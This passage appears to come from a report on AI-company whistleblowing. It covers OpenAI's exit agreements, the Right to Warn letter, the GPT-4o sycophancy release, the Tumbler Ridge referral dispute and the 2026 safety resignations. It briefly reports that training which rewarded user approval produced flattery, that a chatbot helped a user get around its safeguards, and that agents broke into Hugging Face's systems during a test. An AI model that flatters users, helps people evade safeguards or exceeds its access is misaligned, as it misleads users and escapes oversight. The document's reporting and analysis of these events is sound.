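The reversal still left some former employees uneasy. Some emails released the recipient from the clause, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Barnes noted that her original contract required both parties to sign any change. OpenAI's promises in May also left it in control of share sales. CNBC found that in at least two sales, the company had let current employees sell up to $10 million of equity each, but former employees only $2 million.

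### Why the company gave way in five days

To fix its exit agreements, OpenAI had to edit a standard form and write to its former staff, but it did not have to delay a product. It lost some power over its critics, though perhaps no court would have upheld that power. The fix would have been just as easy in 2019, and GM turned down a change to its key that cost less than a dollar a car. Companies under pressure can readily make easy or inexpensive fixes, but something other than the ease of the fix has to create that pressure.

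The evidence explains part of the difference between the two companies' responses. Facebook could argue about what its slides meant, whereas OpenAI's critics objected to a contract that its executives had signed. The dates only partly support this explanation. Altman apologised four days before Vox published the documents, so their publication cannot explain his first concession, although Piper had already reported that she had seen the agreement. Publication better explains the wider promise of 22 May.

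Current staff also had a stake, because nearly all of them would leave one day and want to keep their equity. Vox's sources described an uproar inside the company. According to CNBC, an employee who resigned in early June wrote on an internal channel of being "shocked and angered" by the news. That message came after the reversal, and nobody has published evidence of what staff said to Altman before it. A quick response probably doesn't require employee self-interest, since Facebook paused its plan for a children's Instagram two weeks after the first *Wall Street Journal* article, and that plan did not threaten its employees' pay. The pause was also easy, because the product did not yet exist.

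OpenAI's response to another disclosure that month was much weaker. *Fortune* reported that the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, had never received the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised it, a fifth of what the company had secured in 2023. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, had just resigned. *OpenAI Fallout*, written soon afterwards, notes that the company had neither explained the failure nor offered to make up for it. The computing power was expensive, OpenAI could dispute what a fifth meant, and few employees outside the team stood to lose anything. Because the two cases differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot establish which difference mattered most. The comparisons with GM and Instagram suggest that low cost made the quick reform of the exit agreements possible, while the documents and staff anger made it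 hard to put off.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Seven people signed by name, including Kokotajlo, Hilton, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any developer to sign by name. He said that he had nothing to warn about at the time and wanted to show that the letter's demands were not aimed only at OpenAI.

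The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow, because they cover illegal acts and many risks from AI were not yet regulated. They asked companies to make four commitments:

1. not to make or enforce agreements against risk-related criticism, or to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
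3. to support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The Right to Warn letter is about procedure and does not accuse any company of a particular safety failure. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Altman that its signatories had "lost confidence" in OpenAI. That phrase does not appear in the letter, but it is close to the wording of a separate statement Kokotajlo made the day the letter was published.

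Most of the argument was over publishing confidential information. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections were necessary but thought this proposal would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged right, and that product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues had brought her into discussions of a launch knowing that she might delay it, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Achiam left out the proposal's condition that other processes must have failed first. His objection still has some force, because the signatories also wanted staff to be free to go public until an adequate anonymous process existed, and they did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate. Saunders and Ziegler defended the demand as a way to make companies build such a process.

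### What companies had conceded by 2026

By mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had largely met the letter's request about non-disparagement, though OpenAI had made its main concession before the letter appeared. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had been removing similar terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June. He said it would not enforce the old terms and that people who had signed them were free to say they had done so. Critics had not accused Anthropic of threatening vested equity. If McCandlish's date is right, Anthropic acted two weeks after Vox's report about OpenAI, but it told the public only after forum users had raised the issue.

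The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scores companies on whether they state clearly that such agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. In the January 2026 results that AIWI quotes, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero.

OpenAI had partly met the request for anonymous reporting. When the letter came out, the company's spokeswoman pointed to an anonymous hotline that had existed since that spring, so the letter did not prompt it. But this was a company hotline, and the signatories had wanted an outside body with technical expertise. OpenAI later published a policy that forbids retaliation and allows reports to government agencies, though AIWI found it unclear how independent the people who handle complaints were from executives.

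It is harder to measure whether a company has a culture of open criticism. The named signatories still seem able to find work, since Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic. But AIWI reports that in February 2026 OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents, to identify who had access to the information. A company may reasonably look for people who leak trade secrets, but the same method can identify an employee who leaked a safety report. The most demanding of the letter's four requests was a promise not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information, and no major developer appears to have made that promise.

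### The complaint to the SEC

Anonymous whistleblowers also reported the agreements to the SEC. Many of the risks described in the open letter were not illegal, but SEC rules restrict agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. Like Haugen, the whistleblowers did not have to prove that the product was dangerous. A press release from the law firm KKC, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), calls the contracts illegal, but no court or regulator is known to have ruled that they are.

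AIWI dates the complaint to July 2024, but it was probably filed slightly earlier. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, a letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July refers to a complaint already filed. The *Washington Post* made the letter public on 13 July. Five senators wrote to Altman that month. On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator and longtime advocate for whistleblowers, told him that the agreements might be stopping staff from making legally protected disclosures.

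Saunders took the wider demands to the Senate in September by attaching the open letter to his testimony (Saunders, 2024). As of mid-2026, neither the SEC nor OpenAI had announced any result of the complaint. The agency does not normally disclose investigations that end without action, so the public cannot tell whether the SEC rejected the complaint, settled the matter informally or never looked into it.

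## ChatGPT: staff warnings before the 2025 sycophancy release and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's exit agreements restricted what people could say after they left, but twice in 2025 the company set aside concerns from staff who still worked there. In April, testers thought an update to ChatGPT felt wrong, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial liked it. In June, some employees wanted to warn the Canadian police about a user who had described gun violence. Managers declined because the case did not meet the company's threshold for doing so. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

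### How training came to reward flattery

*Sycophancy* in a chatbot is a tendency to seek the user's approval at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a model can learn to make its answers look better to the people who rate them without improving them. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

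The post-mortem traces this to training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose that training gives a weight *w* to the quality of an answer and the rest to users' approval:

reward = *w* × quality + (1 − *w*) × approval.

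Suppose a frank answer about a bad business plan scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. When the weight on quality, *w*, is 0.9, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. When *w* is 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI's early diagnosis was similar to this invented example. It believed that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

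### The testers' objection and the release

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and personality, safety tests, and hands-on trials by experienced staff. It then ran an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with those for the existing version. The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

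Four employees told the reporters that one candidate version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. But the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH in what staff called a "vibe check" and thought it felt off. OpenAI said it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released HH and later called the decision "the wrong call".

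The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the testers had already identified the sycophancy, and OpenAI's account understates how much the company knew.

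Like Boisjoly at Thiokol, the testers had observations but no numbers to support them. The A/B test produced numbers, but it was a poor test for sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the answers. A sycophantic model gives people answers they like, so a more sycophantic one might have scored even higher.

### A rollback to an earlier sycophantic version

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and one got it to say that a café selling soggy cereal "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users could see the fault themselves, so no one had to leak it, and OpenAI already had an older model to restore.

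That older model, which OpenAI had released in late March, was also sycophantic, though less so, and the rollback therefore only reduced the problem. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to start treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if they were hard to measure and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. The promise to act on testers' judgement matters most, because a test for sycophancy will not catch other faults that nobody has thought to measure. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI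 keeps that promise if it published how often testers objected and how it responded.

### What OpenAI knew about vulnerable users

Staff had worried about emotional dependence on chatbots well before HH. In 2020 OpenAI supplied the language model behind Replika, an app that let people create AI companions, and some users said they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues argued that adults should be free to use the app as they wished. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

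More evidence arrived shortly before the April release. In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because lonely or unhappy people use it more. In March 2025 Altman received many emails from people who thought the chatbot understood them as nobody else had, and he asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

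By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, had sued that August. He began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and, in *Helping people when they need it most*, that its filters had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

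The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The newspaper describes the cases as running through the spring and summer, but HH was the default for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of them. The cases are better evidence about the versions before and after HH, and about OpenAI's failure to look for distress. Reporters' case counts also cannot show how many of these people would have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

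### Estimating how many users were in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published its own estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages come to:

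0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania;

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025. The same percentages of that number would have been 350,000 and 750,000 people.

The estimates depend heavily on how accurately OpenAI's system detects rare conversations. If it wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, it would produce about 400,000 false cases a week, most of the total for psychosis and mania. Missed cases would make the estimates too low. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the results a lot, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Any group of 800 million people includes many with these conditions, so the estimates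 do not show that ChatGPT made anybody ill, but they do show that even a small change in the chatbot's tone reaches a very large number of vulnerable people.

Some of OpenAI's later changes seem to have worked. Clinicians it recruited compared GPT-4o with an updated version of GPT-5, which had replaced it as the default model. They judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 safer, though it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model.

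OpenAI still faced commercial pressure after making ChatGPT safer. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One goal was to increase daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That month Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI later dismissed an executive who had opposed this "adult mode"; the reasons for the dismissal remain in dispute.

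### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* adds that some saw a possible threat to real people, while others doubted the case met the standard for a referral. Management decided against contacting the police, and OpenAI banned the account.

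OpenAI's standard for alerting police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said it had seen no credible or imminent planning, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). OpenAI may have been right in June that the attack was not imminent, since it came eight months later. If so, the problem was the standard itself rather than how managers applied it.

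On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. The *Journal* made the earlier debate public the following week.

Lawsuits by victims, families and school staff describe a clearer warning than the first press reports did. The plaintiffs allege that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that the safety team recommended a referral and that leaders vetoed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They also claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, and that OpenAI was protecting its reputation. Kwon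 called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision.

British Columbia, which sued in September 2026, says that Altman was among the leaders who overruled the safety staff. It bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). No court has yet tested any of these claims. OpenAI accepts that reviewers considered a referral and that the company made none. Who made the decision and how united the reviewers were remain in dispute.

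The messages would help settle how serious the warning was. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that the province says OpenAI has refused to let it see them. An American journalist published some of them in September, and *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that they showed the chatbot teaching the attacker how to get around its safeguards.

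### What changed after the shooting

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, sent them a letter that is the fullest statement of OpenAI's position (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that the company had made its criteria for referring cases to the police more flexible. Reviewers could now refer a case even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts on mental health and behaviour would help with difficult cases. She said that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the June account to the police. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who returned. OpenAI had found a second account belonging to the attacker after the police named her.

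According to the letter, work on the new criteria began "several months ago", which would be before the attack. Global News asked when the changes took effect but got no answer. If the looser rule was already in force by early February, OpenAI had a standard that would have caught the June account but had not applied it to old cases. A company that relaxes such a threshold could at least review the cases that had narrowly missed the old one.

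The government got these commitments quickly by threatening to legislate. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister had warned of new laws unless OpenAI changed its approach. Altman later apologised to the town in a public letter that British Columbia's premier called "grossly insufficient", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada Shooting Victims* (2026).

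The disagreement inside OpenAI continued. In May 2026 the *Journal* reported that staff at a meeting had pushed the company to make more police referrals than its typical 15 to 30 a year, and that its lawyers had argued for users' privacy. The figures come from a short Inshorts summary, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, so they are less certain than the contents of O'Leary's letter.

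### The case for a high threshold

Shortly after the attack, Michael Geist, a Canadian writer on technology law, warned against lowering the threshold for reporting conversations to the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that a duty to report suspicious conversations would push companies to watch users more closely and could expose innocent people to police investigations. He expects such a duty to spread to nearly everything people write, since emails, texts and stored documents also pass through technology companies. He thinks OpenAI should be judged on its process and on whether it followed that process. He would require companies to publish their standards and annual figures for disclosures to the police.

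These objections are serious, particularly for people who talk to a chatbot because they are afraid to tell anyone else. A novelist, a frightened teenager and a future attacker may all describe a shooting, and a police visit could do real harm to the first two. If users expect the company to call the police, some may stop mentioning violent thoughts, and the company would lose the chance to steer them towards help.

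British Columbia's complaint says that OpenAI already had the attacker's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). This shows that OpenAI could have made the call, but it doesn't address Geist's worry about what would happen if every company had to make many more.

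It is also uncertain whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack, although the province claims it would have. Officers had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. They might have done nothing more after a call. But this history also makes a referral look more valuable, because the police could have connected the messages with a household they knew had contained guns. OpenAI and the police each had some of the relevant information, as different departments at General Motors had.

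### What more caution would have cost

OpenAI could have heeded the April testers with fairly little disruption. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If testers had objected to all five, each objection had caused a two-week delay, and only one had been justified, the four false alarms would have delayed improvements by a total of eight weeks. Users would still have had the existing chatbot in the meantime. OpenAI might have lost some users to competitors, and a team with a permanent veto might start to block changes it merely disliked. Even so, a short delay to look into an objection seems worthwhile when hundreds of millions of people will use the result.

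A false alarm to the police costs more because it falls on a particular person. Let *p* be the chance that a user will carry out an attack, *e* the chance that a referral would prevent it, and *k* the number of false alarms worth accepting to prevent one attack. A referral is worthwhile when

*p* × *e* × *k* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 / (1 + *ek*).

Suppose police would prevent one attack in five. Someone who would accept 1,000 false alarms to prevent one attack should want a referral whenever *p* is above about 0.5 per cent. For someone who would accept only 20, the threshold is 20 per cent. The requirement of "imminent and credible" risk suits the second person much better. Reviewers cannot measure *p* this precisely, but the calculation shows that a person can be right to report a threat even if they think it will probably come to nothing.

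The number of false alarms also depends on who makes the final decision. An automated system that sent its flags straight to the police and wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 would report about 80,000 innocent people out of 800 million weekly users. Human review makes a looser referral rule far less intrusive. Ten times the 15 to 30 referrals that OpenAI reportedly made each year would have been 150 to 300. Even if only one of 300 had concerned a real attacker, 299 people would have faced a needless police inquiry, fewer than one in 2.6 million weekly users. Many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting, if the police handled the inquiries carefully.

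Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether ten times as many referrals would have included the June account, because that depends on how many other cases worried the company's reviewers as much. The annual figures Geist proposes would count the cases a company referred to the police, but they should also count those in which reviewers recommended a referral and managers refused. Readers could then estimate roughly how many more people the company would refer if managers followed their staff's advice.

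## The public resignations and staff letters of 2026

OpenAI's staff argued over the Tumbler Ridge account in private, and the public learned of the argument from a newspaper. During 2026, more employees of AI developers voiced their fears directly to the public. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within three weeks, Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down, two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, and six companies had signed a safety accord with the White House. Other researchers had given similar warnings for years, with much less effect.

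### Warnings that had little effect

The fear that AI could kill everyone was already public. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). When the question specified that the cause would be people losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10 per cent. A single cause cannot be likelier than all causes combined, so the answers must have depended partly on the wording.

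AI Impacts ran a later survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18 per cent, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About nine in ten people contacted did not reply, and people worried about the subject may have been more likely to answer. Neither survey tied its figures to a particular company, so no company had to explain them.

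Jan Leike criticized OpenAI by name when he resigned in May 2024. He had co-led the Superalignment team, and he wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic later that month. That September, Saunders gave the Senate a letter warning that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and only weak duties to tell governments what they knew.

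Two more researchers left in the same week of February 2026. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote in the *New York Times* that users had created an "archive of human candor" by confiding in the chatbot, and that advertising could give OpenAI a reason to influence them in ways nobody yet understands. Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, announced that "the world is in peril". Scripps News reported that he also suggested it had become difficult to make sure the organisation's principles guided its actions.

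The public was already paying attention to AI. That week, a post by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer about how AI would change people's jobs and lives drew 56 million views in 36 hours. But Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". Hitzig objected to a business plan, and Sharma's statement was too general for a colleague to confirm or a legislator to act on.

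### From the July letter to Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, it said that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. The Daily Wire described it in stronger terms, as a petition "begging" the American government to force a speed limit on AI.

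The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and co-founder Jared Kaplan, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Signing was hardly internal dissent for employees of these companies, who took little risk by signing a statement that their own leaders had signed.

Coxon made a bolder accusation. He was 27 and had spent three years on *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had worked on making models more capable, not on a safety team. In his account, the two companies left the same problem unaddressed for different reasons. He wrote that many of OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

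He called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under but did not claim it was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's efforts were sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He also said events could be out of control by the end of 2027.

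Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic supported him within about a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on *alignment* (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

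The two men confirmed Coxon's account of his colleagues' fears, but not all of his other claims. Hubinger thought Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was not acting responsibly.

Hubinger's number was close to the survey results, although it applied to the next ten years and the 2022 survey had no time limit. It was a personal judgement, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI company "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. His statement was new because the person responsible for the problem at a leading developer had put his name to the figure and said that his employer had no plan.

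That autumn Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, published interviews with current and former staff of AI developers on the website frominside.ai. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, who had signed the Right to Warn letter, put it at 10 per cent or more and called that figure absurdly high. He said he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk.

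Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 when SMARTmania described the series. Palisade acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety staff are overrepresented. The interviews show that some well-informed people hold these views, but not how common the views are inside the companies.

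### Robinson's complaint about safety culture

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in the autumn, gave outsiders more to check. In his three and a half years there, he helped draft the company's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches. His essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", criticized iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", as quoted in *The Indian Express*.

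Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted new science that could show whether models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones. His most concrete claim, in an extract published in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, was that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or running nuclear reactors without a meltdown. OpenAI could refute this by naming employees who have that experience.

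According to Mint, OpenAI replied that it was working with more external evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company had paused some training that summer and autumn. But the reported reply does not address the lack of staff from other safety professions, and pausing after an incident is an example of the approach Robinson criticised.

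Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had opposed part of the Right to Warn letter in 2024, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the company, regretted helping to popularise iterative deployment. He accepted that some lessons come only from real use, but he objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, because this speeds up shipping without teaching the company anything. The 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users may be an example.

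An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" defended the practice. He argued that if the world has now learned that it is too dangerous to scale AI much further, it learned this through iterative deployment. This is a fair point about faults nobody could have foreseen, but it doesn't answer Brundage's complaint about known ones. Mowshowitz, by contrast, criticised Robinson for asking too little. He thought the methods of aviation and nuclear power would have been right for the models of six months earlier but would not be enough for superintelligence.

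### Are the warnings marketing?

Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Critics also say that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation that would favour established companies. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and Nolan reports that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. Employees who own shares may therefore gain from publicity. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind says in her frominside.ai interview that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

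This explanation does not fit Coxon well, because he left the industry before any of his Anthropic equity had vested. He denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt". Hubinger had more to gain, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product is an unlikely way to promote it. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, had earlier called Anthropic's alerts a "sales pitch". After the September statements he remained sceptical of the company's motives, but he demanded that its share sale wait until somebody had investigated the claims.

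Lobbying is better evidence of what a company wants than the tone of its warnings. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what they publicly support. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

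Anthropic faced a similar charge over a draft federal bill it had circulated. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only by proving an imminent risk before one particular federal court, and each order would expire after 45 days. States could no longer require companies to publish safety plans or submit to independent evaluation. The podcast host Rob Wiblin sets out these terms in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* and argues that they would make a dangerous project extremely hard to stop. However, someone who resigns in protest is not responsible for her former employer's lobbying.

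The lack of detail is a more serious problem. Axios called the warnings "vague" and "impossible to validate or appraise", although it also thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made a similar complaint in 2024. Frances Haugen gave journalists thousands of pages that Facebook had to explain, whereas Coxon published no documents and described no particular decision. This was partly because he was warning about systems that do not exist yet, so he could not document a fault in them.

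Some of the staff's claims can be checked. An independent survey could test whether senior employees are more worried than junior ones, and Anthropic could publish its plan for superintelligence, if it has one. No similar check could verify a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* also criticises the frominside.ai interviews for offering no shared solution, and without one it is harder for a government to know how to respond.

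### How one person's reluctance can silence a group

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's work can help explain why only some resignations prompt colleagues to act too. In his *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), each person has a *threshold*, the number of other people who must act before they will.

Suppose that 100 employees share a worry, and each will speak up once a certain number of the others have. If these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 speaks first. That prompts the person with a threshold of 1, the two of them prompt the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

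If the threshold of 1 is changed to 2, the first person speaks, but nobody is willing to be second, so the other 99 stay silent. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51.

The same thing can be written as a formula. Let *F*(*r*) be the number of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. If *r*ₜ people have spoken by one day, the number who have spoken by the next is

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*r*ₜ),

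and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the first group *F*(*r*) is always *r* + 1 until everyone has spoken. In the second group *F*(1) = 1, so it stops after one person.

An outsider who counted the people who spoke out would conclude that the first group was alarmed and the second was content, although their views are nearly the same. If the model is right, a company can keep a whole department quiet by discouraging one or two people who would have spoken out early.

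In his newsletter, Mowshowitz applies a similar idea to 2026, calling Coxon the "tipping point" of a "preference cascade", in which people stop hiding their views as they see others speak openly. Hubinger's post began with a statement that Coxon was correct, so at least one colleague was responding to him. Coxon also claimed that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private, which would be preference falsification. On this account, the earlier resignations could be cases in which one person spoke out and no one followed.

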